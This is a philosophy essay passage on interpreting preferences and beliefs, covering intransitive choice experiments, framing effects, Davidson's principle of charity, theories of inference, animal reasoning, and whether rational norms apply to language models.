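Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble he chose more than half the time. Davidson and Carlsmith found almost no circles when they used this method. But someone's most frequent choices can form a circle even if his ranking is transitive at every moment, because the ranking may change. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), describe an academic who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of the places changes, but it is transitive every time.

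Changing rankings can't explain everything, however. If every ranking a person has is transitive, and the probability of each ranking stays the same throughout the experiment, then for any three options

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Subject 3's choices show why. He chose d over e every time, which suggests that he always ranked d above e. If so, any ranking that put a above d also put a above e. He chose a over d 60% of the time, so he should have chosen a over e at least 60% of the time. He did so only 25% of the time, which gives 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35.

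With only 20 choices per pair, a student could exceed the limit by luck. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data, only Subject 3 exceeded it by a statistically significant margin, though Subject 6 was borderline. Subject 1 chose e over a 17 times out of 20 and looks at least as circular as Subject 3, but his choices did not differ significantly from what changing transitive rankings could produce. Even Subject 3's result may be due to luck. It would occur by chance about once in a hundred times, and Tversky started with eighteen students, so the chance that at least one would look this inconsistent is about one in six.

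Regenwetter and colleagues then ran the experiment again with eighteen students at the University of Illinois, without screening anyone out. They used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a set of gambles with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. Each student made 818 choices. Of the 54 sets of results, only two broke the limit significantly, which is about what we would expect by chance. But both came from the same student, Respondent 16, which is harder to explain by chance. This student may have had circular preferences, or the student's tastes may have drifted during the session, which would violate an assumption of the test.

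Tversky's conclusion also remained controversial because his analysis did not allow participants to have different true rankings, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. In three new tests, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any rule of the kind Tversky described. Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024) continue the debate in *Violations of transitive preference*, comparing explanations on which people trade off every feature of the options with explanations on which they ignore some. So there is no good evidence that circular preferences are common, even among gambles designed to produce them.

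But passing the test doesn't show that someone has transitive preferences either. A student who tossed a coin for every choice would pass easily, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. Regenwetter and colleagues included some pairs in which one gamble was obviously better, partly to discourage this. They also accept that some mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. An interpreter can say that Subject 1 has transitive preferences that keep changing, or that he consistently follows a rule that makes his preferences circular. An interpreter who chooses the first option can say only how often Subject 1 prefers one gamble to another.

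### The same options in different words

People much more reliably break another norm, that preferences shouldn't depend on how the options are described. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people. They could choose a programme that would save 200, or one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another 155 students read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. With the first, 400 people would die, and with the second, there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain outcome. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other description.

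Some people who seem to break the norms may have been consistent. A student who reads that "200 people will be saved" might not assume that the other 400 will die. Lee reports that psychologists have begun to check how participants understand such questions, because a sensible reading may differ from the one the experimenter intended. But if a student took the two descriptions to mean the same thing, she had no single preference between the programmes. An interpreter can still say that she wants fewer people to die, and that she avoids risks when outcomes are described as lives saved but takes risks when they are described as lives lost.

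Preference reversals cause more trouble for Ramsey's method. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose between a safe bet and a risky one in each of several pairs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the risky one.

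Ramsey's observer works out the woman's utilities by finding sums of money that match her gambles. With these students, an observer who relied on prices would rank many of the bets in the opposite order from one who relied on choices. Lee points out that Davidson and Suppes would have had to treat a reversal as indifference, because they took each choice to show that the person liked the chosen option at least as much as the other. But indifferent students would have reversed about equally often in both directions, and reversals in one direction were rare. Indifference also can't explain why 72% chose the certain programme under one description and 22% under the other.

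### When may an interpreter call someone irrational?

Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five versions of the rule that interpreters should avoid finding people irrational:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not favour the interpretation that they are irrational.
3. Do not judge them irrational without an empirically supported account of what they are doing instead.
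4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge them irrational.

They defend the third and think the last two would prevent us from understanding people. Suppose one hospital has 15 births a day and another has 45. The chance that more than 60% of the babies born on a given day are boys is about 15% at the small hospital but only about 7% at the large one. Many people think such days are equally likely at both. They seem either not to know that small samples vary more or not to apply this knowledge. Training in statistics improves people's answers to such problems, which would be puzzling if they had already been reasoning correctly.

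Thagard and Nisbett also have practical objections to strong charity. If we insist that people already reason well, we can't help them reason better. And if we assume that our opponents never make mistakes in reasoning, we may conclude that they disagree with us out of selfishness.

Thagard and Nisbett admit that charity is more plausible for choices than for inferences. Many different beliefs and desires could lie behind a choice, so we can rarely rule out every combination that would make it sensible. For example, people who bet badly in experiments may be betting for fun or to protect their self-esteem. But they don't think we have to accept such an explanation without independent evidence, much as we needed evidence that Maurice was afraid of being a coward. On their rule, we may say that Subject 3 broke the norm of transitivity, because we can say what he was doing instead.

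Grüne-Yanoff (2008) goes further in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, arguing that an explanation of an action need not show the person to be rational at all. It only has to be intelligible, meaning that a general rule lets us derive what she intended to do from her attitudes, but doesn't let us derive everything.

Grüne-Yanoff uses the card task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason as an example. Four cards show A, B, 2 and 3, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has an even number on the other. They should turn over A and 3, since an A on the back of the 3 would break the rule. Most people make the mistake of turning over only the A. Grüne-Yanoff explains this by saying that they can infer q from "if p then q" and p, but don't infer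 "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q".

Grüne-Yanoff's other examples are less convincing. In the nineteenth century, neighbouring regions of southern Germany had very different customs about breastfeeding, and more infants died where fewer mothers breastfed. He says that mothers copied their neighbours even though they could see that more children survived elsewhere. But to learn from this, a mother would have had to compare villages and separate the effect of breastfeeding from everything else that differed between them. Copying the people around her might have been a sensible policy, even though it turned out badly.

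### A background of rationality

Davidson called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason". As with the boy at the lemonade stand, an interpreter can identify the mistake about the hospitals only because the people who make it are otherwise reasonable. They know what a hospital is, understand the question, and don't think a baby can be born in both hospitals at once.

The same is true of Subject 3. Tversky could interpret his choices only by assuming that he could see the discs, understood that a larger black area meant a better chance, and preferred winning more money to winning less. But his preferences among the five gambles formed a stable circle, rather than being mostly transitive with an occasional lapse, and we understand the circle because he applied one rule across all ten pairs. So the interpreter needed a background of rationality, but that background did not have to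 include transitivity. This reply supports Davidson's claim that people must be largely rational, but not his view that a single failure of transitivity would leave us with no preferences to talk about.

Grüne-Yanoff makes a similar point about Davidson's comparison with length. He argues that we can define a systematic connection between choices and intransitive preferences, so someone could regularly break the norm of transitivity and it would still make sense to say what they prefer. He also denies that reasoning that is bad but systematic is partly rational. Someone who always infers p from "if p then q" and q is no more rational than someone who follows no rule, but we can still explain what they think.

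Davidson's reply also seems circular. In *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation*, Labinaz points out that an interpreter needs to see a person as rational to know what her beliefs are about, but can't tell whether they fit together rationally until he knows what they are about. This is less of a problem than it seems, because he can work out at the same time what her beliefs are about and whether they fit together. Ramsey's observer similarly attributes credences and utilities that jointly fit a person's choices, and revises them if they fail to predict the next one.

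### Slips and divided minds

Subject 3's apparently circular preferences are hard to explain as slips from a transitive ranking. The transitive ranking that fits him best is probably a, b, c, d, e, in order of the prizes. If that was his ranking, he slipped in 15 of his 20 choices between a and e and in 12 of 20 between b and e, but never between d and e. Someone who does the same thing 15 times out of 20 is not making a slip in any ordinary sense. Regenwetter and colleagues make the same complaint about models of noise that allow error rates close to 50%. Models of noise are more plausible when a person nearly always chooses the same way. If Subject 3 had chosen c over d 19 times and d over c once, and the rest of his choices had been as consistent, it would be natural to ignore the exception.

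The framing results are also hard to explain as slips. Carelessness would make students choose more randomly under both descriptions, but it would not lead most of them to take the certain option under one and the gamble under the other.

In the 1980s Davidson tried to allow for more serious irrationality by dividing the mind. According to Lee, Davidson thought a mind could have partly independent parts, each more consistent than the whole. One part might believe "p" while another believes "not p", although nobody could consciously believe "p and not p".

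This idea helps most with self-deception. Grüne-Yanoff describes someone who sees that p is true and believes that p leads to q, but hates the thought of q so much that he says p is false. Suppose a man has found a lump in his neck and insists that it isn't there, because a lump might mean cancer. If part of his mind still believes the lump is there, we would expect him to avoid mirrors and change the subject when someone mentions doctors, and we can check whether he does.

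Dividing the mind explains very little about Subject 3's choices. We could say that one part of him ranks the gambles by prize and another by chance, so that each has a transitive ranking. But we would still have to explain why the first part chooses between a and b and the second between a and e. The obvious answer is that he ignores small differences in chance, which explains his choices without dividing him. Lee says that if we divide the mind, preference reversals would also have to come from different parts of it, but Davidson did not develop this explanation.

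Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, argues that a part of the mind could be so irrational that it breaks even the limits Davidson sets for such parts. His example is Freud's id, which deals with wishes by a primitive kind of wish-fulfilment. Freud does not have to be right, because the argument only requires that such a part be scientifically possible. A defender of Davidson could reply that this part has no beliefs of its own and merely interferes with those of the whole person. Gibson rejects this way of excluding such processes. But whether the id has beliefs is much the same question as whether a very irrational creature does, so someone who already agrees with Davidson has little reason to accept the example.

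### Which standard do real interpreters use?

Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people attribute beliefs for many purposes besides explaining or predicting what someone does, such as judging her, influencing her, or managing what others think of her. He describes a priest and a deacon who know a parishioner equally well. She comes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but says in Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". The priest thinks she believes in the resurrection, because he regards taking part in church life as the surest sign of belief. The deacon takes her doubts at face value and thinks she doesn't believe in it.

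If a priest thinks a parishioner believes in the resurrection and a deacon thinks she doesn't, Davidson would say that at least one of them is wrong, because the correct interpretation is the one that makes her most intelligible. Curry disagrees, citing evidence that people learn different ways of attributing beliefs in different cultures, and that even within a culture, people with different backgrounds and aims interpret the same behaviour differently. He concludes that interpretivists must either stop treating norms of interpretation as helping determine what someone believes, or accept that different norms do so in different contexts. He prefers to drop the norms. On his view, the parishioner believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's idea of that belief but not relative to the deacon's, and neither man is mistaken.

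This is plausible for the parishioner because the two men agree about everything she is disposed to do, think and feel, and disagree only about whether to call it belief. We might similarly disagree about whether Subject 3 "really" prefers e to a. Someone who wants to win money from him will say yes, because he usually chooses e. A friend giving him advice might say that he cares about prizes and is bad at judging chances. But if the friend predicts that he will choose a next time, the prediction will probably be wrong. So people's purposes can justify describing the same dispositions differently, but don't affect whether their predictions are correct.

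Curry also keeps a role for rationality. He says our ideas of particular beliefs work best when they pick out dispositions to act in ways that would achieve the believer's goals if the world were as she takes it to be. This is close to what Davidson and Lewis require, but Curry thinks people interpret one another this way because of evolution and social pressure, not because belief requires it.

### How much irrationality is too much?

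Labinaz notes that Davidson asks for "a large degree" of rationality in one place, "basic" rationality in another and "enough" in a third, without saying how much that is. It is also unclear how to measure it. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the problem with shapes numbered from 0 to 101. Suppose a woman prefers the higher-numbered shape in every pair except one. If she prefers 0 to 2, her preferences contain one circle of three, since she also prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0. If instead she prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 such circles, one for each number in between. A limit on the number of circles would treat these two cases very differently, even though changing a single preference would make her perfectly consistent in either case.

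Grüne-Yanoff's condition suggests a less arbitrary limit. His example is "tonk", a connective that the philosopher Arthur Prior invented. From p we may infer "p tonk q", and from "p tonk q" we may infer q, so anyone who reasoned with tonk could get from any belief to any other. If we attributed these rules to a woman who believes it will rain, we would have to say that she also believes it won't, along with every other claim. Her behaviour could never count against this interpretation, so the interpretation wouldn't explain anything she does.

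This requirement on explanations gives us a reason to stop attributing beliefs at some point, but, as Ellis objected to Davidson, it doesn't follow that a person we can't explain has no beliefs. The limit is also vague in practice, because a rule may predict nineteen choices out of twenty or only eleven. Nor does the condition set a minimum amount of rationality, since someone who always makes the same mistake in logic would meet it.

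Grüne-Yanoff does accept one limit on content. He thinks it makes no sense to attribute to someone both the belief that A and the belief that not A at the same time. Thagard and Nisbett reject even this limit. They quote Hegel's statement that a moving thing is here and not here at the same moment, and argue that we should translate it as a contradiction because Hegel meant to challenge the law that forbids contradictions. They are surely right about the translation, but we can tell that Hegel meant the contradiction only because he argues for it, and his argument again gives us a great deal of ordinary reasoning to interpret him by.

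When no rule connects someone's attitudes with what he does, we have to look for another kind of explanation. Suppose a student in Tversky's experiment chose each gamble in every pair exactly half the time. He might have been taking whichever card was on the left. Tversky varied the positions at random, so this habit would have made his choices look random. If we discovered the habit, we could predict all his choices without attributing any preference between the gambles to him. If we found no such habit, we might still say that he was bored and wanted to go home, which would explain why he was willing to pick any card but not why he picked the one he did.

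## Must an agent already reason for the norms to apply to it?

The student who always took the card on the left had no preference between the gambles, but he understood them and could have formed one by thinking about which was better. A marble that always rolls into the left-hand channel of a toy could not have done so. The norms of rational choice seem to apply to the student, even while he ignores them, but not to the marble. The obvious explanation is that only the student can reason.

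But this explanation seems to make attribution circular:

1. To find out what something believes and wants, an interpreter assumes that it is largely rational.
2. Only something subject to the norms of rationality can be rational or irrational.
3. Only something that can reason is subject to those norms.
4. To reason is to move from some attitudes to others, so only something with attitudes can reason.

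An interpreter who assumes that something is rational has already assumed that it reasons and has beliefs. If so, he can't treat finding a rational pattern as evidence that it has beliefs.

The interpreter can't avoid the circle by working everything out at once, as Ramsey's observer does with credences and utilities, because equations like Ramsey's may have a solution even for something that has no credences, just as the axioms for lotteries fit a ranking of mountains by height. Premise 3 is the doubtful step in the circle, because "reason" can mean several things.

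### Conforming and following

Suppose a marble rolls left unless a gate blocks the left channel, in which case it rolls right. The marble's path then conforms to the logical rule "left or right, not left, so right", but nothing in the marble represents the channels or the gate.

A driver who is thinking about dinner notices a barrier across one of the two bridges into town and turns towards the other. She also conforms to the rule, and the contents of her mental states, including her beliefs about the bridges, explain why. If she had thought there was a third bridge, she might have gone there instead.

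The woman who finds her coat empty and concludes that her keys must be in the car goes further, because she follows the rule. That is, she takes two of her beliefs to support a conclusion, and believes the conclusion for that reason.

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, uses the rule that one should answer emails immediately to illustrate the difference between conforming to a rule and following it. Someone who answers a message at once because she is bored conforms to the rule without following it.

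It is harder to say how following a rule differs from merely conforming to it because of the content of one's thoughts. Boghossian describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. Discussing the same case, Shea accepts that the second thought arises because of the content of the first, and looks for what else a transition needs to count as an inference.

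### Carroll's tortoise

The missing ingredient might be a belief that the conclusion follows from the premises. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows what goes wrong if we treat this belief as another premise. Achilles wants the tortoise to accept a short argument from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
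- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles adds D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, they have written down about a thousand steps.

Lewis Carroll's tortoise believes every premise it could need but never draws the conclusion. Anyone who reasons must at some point draw a conclusion from premises without first accepting another premise that permits it. The same is true of choice. A woman who believes that she should take the umbrella, and that she should do what she believes she should, must still choose to take it.

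### The taking condition

Boghossian nevertheless holds that a person makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this. He calls this the taking condition. It explains why the depressive isn't inferring anything. It also explains why a mathematician who took her premises to guarantee her conclusion would be upset to learn that her argument was not deductively valid, while a scientist who took hers only to make it probable might not mind. Finally, it explains why hardly anyone could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but without the proof an ordinary person can't see them as supporting it.

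It is hard to say what "taking" is. If it is a belief that serves as a premise, Carroll's regress begins. If it is a background belief, we must explain how it differs from a belief on which a person bases her conclusion, and basing is what we were trying to understand. Boghossian also considers whether it is enough that she would mention the premises if someone asked for her reasons. He replies that her answer may be good evidence of why she drew the conclusion, but can't make it true that she drew it for those reasons.

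Following a rule looked more promising to Boghossian. But suppose that a woman follows the email rule by keeping it in mind, noticing that a message has arrived, and concluding that she must answer. She has made an inference to follow the rule, so if every inference also requires following a rule, she can never begin. Boghossian concluded that we probably have to accept rule-following as basic and give up trying to analyse it.

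Boghossian later became more optimistic. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he compares taking to a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. The intention guides his strokes even though he doesn't stop to infer anything from it. Taking could guide a thinker in the same way without her being aware of it. The comparison makes it plausible that the regress can be stopped, but it doesn't show how to recognise when a rule is guiding a thinker.

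### Broome's account

*Comments on Boghossian* (Broome 2012) proposes an analysis that is easier to test. A person follows a rule when she acts on a disposition both to do something and for it to seem right to her relative to that rule. When something seems right to her, she recognises that it could be wrong. If she picks 125 as a random number, she has nothing to check. If she says that 9 × 6 is 54, she can check by subtracting 6 from 60, and she would stop thinking her answer right if the check failed. The depressive presumably has no idea how to check his second thought against the first.

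A person can make mistakes in following a rule, and the rule itself may be bad. Someone who makes a mistake in a long addition has still been calculating. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, suggests that the right answer by her own rule is the one she would get most often if she repeated the sum. So an answer can seem right to her but be wrong by her own rule, even if her way of adding is eccentric.

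On this account a reasoner doesn't have to think about reasons. Broome gives the example of someone who avoids stepping on the lines in the pavement. This person follows a rule, and treading on a line seems wrong to him, but he may believe he has no reason to avoid the lines and think himself silly for doing so.

The account also covers reasoning about what to do, which matters for attributing preferences. Suppose a woman intends to raise money for famine relief, believes that running a sponsored marathon is the best way to do it, and forms an intention to run one. The belief linking her premises to her conclusion would be that if she raises the money, and a marathon is the best way, then she runs a marathon. She may not believe this beforehand, since people don't always take the best means to their ends. Even if she does, the belief could equally well lead her to predict that she will run,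 instead of intending to. Broome concludes that the process is reasoning because she is disposed to follow a rule, not because she has a linking belief.

### Do these accounts demand too much?

A boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and works out that the friend must be hiding somewhere else. He seems to be reasoning, but may not have the concept of one claim supporting another. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) use this point about children and animals to argue that a reasoner doesn't have to represent her premises as supporting her conclusion, though they accept that she treats them as supporting it.

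Defenders of the taking condition point out that it is very odd to infer from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence of this. Their condition would explain why, since if inferring includes taking the horoscope as evidence, you would be contradicting yourself. McHugh and Way reply that going against your own judgement is irrational in any case. It is just as odd to believe something while believing there is no reason to believe it. But we can't explain this by saying that every belief comes with a second belief that there is a reason for the first, because the second would then need a third, and so on.

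Others reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that unconscious processes can't satisfy the taking condition, but concludes that we should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

Boghossian answers that he is interested in the kind of inference for which a person can be responsible. We criticise people, including children, for jumping to conclusions, but we don't blame anyone for digesting badly. He thinks children probably acquire a basic idea of what follows from what at about three or four. In his view, animals don't make inferences in this sense, because it is hard to see how they could have done otherwise. This is a reasonable way to pick out a kind of inference, but it doesn't show that animals have no beliefs,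 or that their beliefs can't be inconsistent.

Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, tries to keep the taking condition in a form that animals could meet. Melis suggests that a thinker may feel more or less sure of a step without thinking about what supports what. In one type of experiment, animals learn to choose one symbol for a dense pattern of dots and another for a sparse one. They have to wait after a mistake, but they can choose a third symbol to skip the trial. Humans and other animals skip mainly the borderline cases, as if they felt unsure. However, these experiments concern what the animal sees, and its confidence in an inference could work differently. In people, feelings of rightness seem to be more closely related to how plausible a conclusion is than to whether it follows from the premises.

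Melis also asks that the step from premises to conclusion be sensitive to the premises. For example, Sam, who hates Real Madrid, learns that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams were playing each other, so the premise supports the conclusion, but Sam would have drawn the same conclusion from almost any premise. An observer can test for this sensitivity, even in a creature that can't talk, by changing the premises and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

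### What must there be besides the pattern?

Dennett thinks an agent need not already reason for the norms to apply to it, because any system we can reliably predict from the intentional stance has beliefs. The interpreter assumes only that the pattern in its behavior will continue, not that the system takes one thing to support another, so the account isn't circular.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that a pattern in behaviour can't be enough for intelligence. He imagines programmers who write down every conversation of up to an hour in which one speaker's remarks are all sensible, and store them in a machine. When a tester types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. Nobody could build this machine, because even if the tester had only ten possible remarks at each of thirty turns, there would be 10³⁰ conversations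 to store. But the machine would talk sensibly for an hour with no intelligence of its own. Block concludes that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. Still, Block's example seems to succeed against anyone who thinks an hour of sensible talk is enough for belief. The replies form a rational pattern, but the programmers did the reasoning that produced it. If the tester says that her keys are in her coat or her car, and later that they aren't in the coat, the machine may print "Try the car". It doesn't infer this from the two remarks, because someone wrote that reply for that exact conversation.

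This gives an interpreter a reason to care about inner processes, but it doesn't show that those processes must involve following a rule. The driver who turned towards the open bridge used what she knew about the bridges, and that already distinguishes her from the machine.

Davidson required much more. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discusses a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it, and barks up an oak, although the cat has climbed a maple. It seems natural to say the dog believes the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. He doubts that the dog has enough other beliefs about trees for the question to have an answer.

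Davidson's main argument concerns surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised, Davidson argues, the man must notice that what he believed differs from how things are, so he must have the concept of a belief that could be false. Davidson thought that a creature could get this concept only by communicating with others. It follows, as Ludwig points out, that a creature has thought, rationality and language together or has none of them.

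Davidson's argument is weakest where it infers from a creature's correcting a mistake that it must be thinking about the mistake. Melis describes a chimpanzee who guesses which cup hides food and then sees that the cup is empty. The chimpanzee can stop representing the food as being in that cup without thinking that her earlier representation was wrong. Davidson could insist that she isn't surprised in his sense, but then he would need another reason to deny that she had a belief.

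Fred Dretske proposed a less demanding condition in "Minimal Rationality" (2006). A creature is minimally rational if it does things for reasons, meaning that the content of its thoughts explains what it does. The reasons don't have to be good, and the creature doesn't have to reason its way to the action. Dretske contrasted this with biological rationality, which is just behaving in ways that help a creature survive and reproduce. Blinking when something flies at the eye is biologically rational, but a creature doesn't do it for a reason.

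In Dretske's example, a bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and gets sick. Later it refuses to eat a viceroy, a butterfly that looks much the same. The bird's inner state now controls what it eats because of what that state indicated about earlier food. The refusal may be a mistake, since the viceroy might be harmless, but the bird refuses for a reason.

Melis similarly proposes that beliefs aim to give an accurate and coherent picture of the world, and that the animal pursues this aim without representing it. This explains how a belief can be defective in a creature that never thinks about its beliefs. The norms of rationality apply to the creature because its states represent something and it uses one representation to arrive at another or to decide what to do. Having an aim or function isn't enough, since hearts also have functions and can be defective, but aren't subject to these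 norms.

### Frogs, plovers and hidden food

A frog will snap at a lead pellet rolled in front of it as if it were a fly, every time. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Hilary Kornblith, whom Boghossian quotes, concludes that the plover reasons, because its representations interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts also interact in this way. Both points seem right. What the plover has learned explains its behaviour, but nothing in the example shows that the plover takes one thing to support another.

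Apes have done something closer to logical inference. In a 2004 experiment by Josep Call, which Melis describes, an ape saw that food had gone into one of two cups, but not which one. The experimenter then showed that one cup was empty. Many apes immediately chose the other without looking inside. They seem to have reasoned "this one or that one, not this one, so that one", but an ape that simply avoided empty cups would have made the same choice.

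The psychologists Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey separated these explanations in a 2016 study of young children. They used four cups in two pairs, with a sticker in one cup of each pair. If the first cup is empty, the second must contain a sticker, while the third and fourth each have a 1/2 chance. A child who only avoids empty cups will choose the second a third of the time, while one who uses the pairing will choose it nearly always. Ferrigno, Huang and Cantlon reported in 2021 that monkeys could solve a similar problem, which is evidence against the view that only language users can make such an inference. But as Melis notes of the two-cup task, an animal might succeed by updating a mental map of where the food probably is, without using anything like the words "or" and "not".

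### An order that animals can learn

To test transitive inference, experimenters usually train an animal on neighbouring pairs from a series of five items, rewarding it for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. They then offer it B and D, which it has never seen together. In 1977 Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers found that squirrel monkeys chose B about 90% of the time. The monkeys can't have done this just by remembering which item had been rewarded more often. Choosing A is always rewarded and choosing E never is, but if the animal sees each pair equally often, B and D are each the rewarded choice half the times they appear.

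Pigeons also choose B, and von Fersen and colleagues suggested in 1991 that they need no inference to do it. Some of an item's value might rub off on the item it appears with. Suppose each item gets a direct value equal to how often it pays, plus a fifth of the value of the better item in its training pair:

V(A) = 1

V(B) = 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7

V(C) = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64

V(D) = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.628

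A pigeon that picks the item with the higher value will choose B over D. Its choices conform to transitivity because numerical values have a fixed order, but it never uses the fact that B beats C and C beats D.

Greg Jensen and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in monkeys in 2019 by giving larger rewards for correct choices of items late in the series. The monkeys made more mistakes than before, but eventually learned to choose by order despite the rewards. So value alone doesn't explain their choices. They probably represent the order of the items, in which case their conformity depends on content. It is harder to tell whether they also follow a rule, because an animal that represents the items in a line can see that B comes before D without drawing a conclusion from two premises.

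### Grey jays and raisins

Thomas Waite (2001) offered grey jays, which store food for the winter, a choice between raisins at different depths in a wire tube. Going further into the tube is presumably more dangerous for a bird.

| Option | Raisins | Distance into the tube |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 28 cm |
| b | 2 | 42 cm |
| c | 3 | 56 cm |

The jays preferred a to b and b to c, but they did not prefer a to c. A fixed trade-off between food and danger cannot explain this, because it would give each option a single value.

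An interpreter has much the same choices as with Tversky's Subject 3. He can say that the jays' preferences break the norm of transitivity, or that he has misdescribed the options. For example, a bird that has just stored several raisins may be less willing to take risks for another, so the same raisins could be worth different amounts to it in different trials. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) similarly found in experiments that starlings could appear irrational because of differences in how well fed they were.

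McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed in 2014 that even an animal that gathers food as fast as possible can choose intransitively, because the options it sees now are evidence about what it will find soon. It may be best to accept an item when one alternative is present but leave it when another is, because the second suggests that something better is about to appear. If something like this explains the jays' choices, they break the norm only when we leave the future out of our description of their options. If not, their circular choices could still come from a simple rule that usually works well in the wild. We would then have evidence that jays have intransitive preferences, but not that they reasoned badly, because we don't know whether they reasoned about the options at all.

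### When is the circle a problem?

An interpreter who uses transitivity only to describe and predict a jay's choices assumes that they fit a certain pattern, and he can discover that they don't. He doesn't assume that the jay reasons. "Rational" here means only "fits the pattern", so the norms can describe a pigeon or Block's machine as well as a person.

A researcher who says that a jay prefers one raisin to two assumes that the bird has states that represent the food and its position, and that the contents of those states help explain its choices. He can test this without assuming that the bird follows rules. He can move the raisins while it watches, let it eat its fill first, or give it new information about the tube, and see whether its choices change as they should. The claim that beliefs and preferences must largely satisfy rational norms applies only to agents with states that help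 explain their choices in this way, since even a marble satisfies a rule of logic without having beliefs or preferences. The animal experiments don't suggest that anything more is required.

The grounds for criticizing a creature depend on the kind of fault the interpreter has in mind. Dretske's bird can be wrong about a butterfly because its internal state has the function of tracking which food is safe. To say that a creature should have known better, the interpreter has to assume that it could have checked its reasoning and corrected it. One of Tversky's students, shown his own circular choices, said that he must have made a mistake. Nobody has found a way to get a jay to show this kind of recognition, which Broome looks for in someone who follows a rule.

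Premise 3 is therefore true only of this last kind of criticism. The interpreter of Tversky's student isn't arguing in a circle, because the interpreter can first work out what the student believes and wants from his choices, and then see from his response to the mistake that he reasons. Davidson can't separate these steps. He thinks that nothing has beliefs without language and the concept of belief, so an interpreter must attribute all of these together. That may work for adults who talk to one another, but it makes it hard to describe a child who can already find a hidden sticker but can't yet say how she knew where it was.

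## Do the norms apply to language models?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. If someone asks a chatbot built on such a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, it will almost certainly say yes, and if she then asks about Sydney, it will say no. These answers are true and consistent. But a marble can conform to a rule of logic without believing anything, so the answers don't settle whether the model has beliefs, or whether it would be irrational if its answers conflicted.

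Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether the norms of rationality apply to a language model depends on the purpose of its training. They are asking whether the model's internal states are open to the same criticism as a person's beliefs, not whether the model is rational in the loose sense in which any system that works well is rational.

### From training to norms

It is tempting to argue that models know a great deal about the world, and that whatever knows something must believe it. Hofweber and colleagues reply that we can learn which animals have passed by from tracks in the snow, but the snow knows nothing about animals. A model might likewise carry information without believing it. They grant that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make such a representation a belief. Their argument runs as follows:

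1. A representation is a belief only if it is supposed to be true, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
2. What a model's representations are supposed to do depends on the purpose of its training.
3. The first stage, pre-training, adjusts the model so that it predicts more accurately how existing texts continue.
4. After this stage alone, a representation is defective if it makes the predictions worse, but not just because it is false.
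5. A model with no further training therefore has no beliefs, and is arational.
6. Further training can reward true answers, which gives the model's representations the additional purpose of being true. They can then be beliefs.
7. Beliefs that contradict one another can't all be true, and credences that break the laws of probability are less accurate than they could have been. So the norms of consistency and probability apply to such a model.

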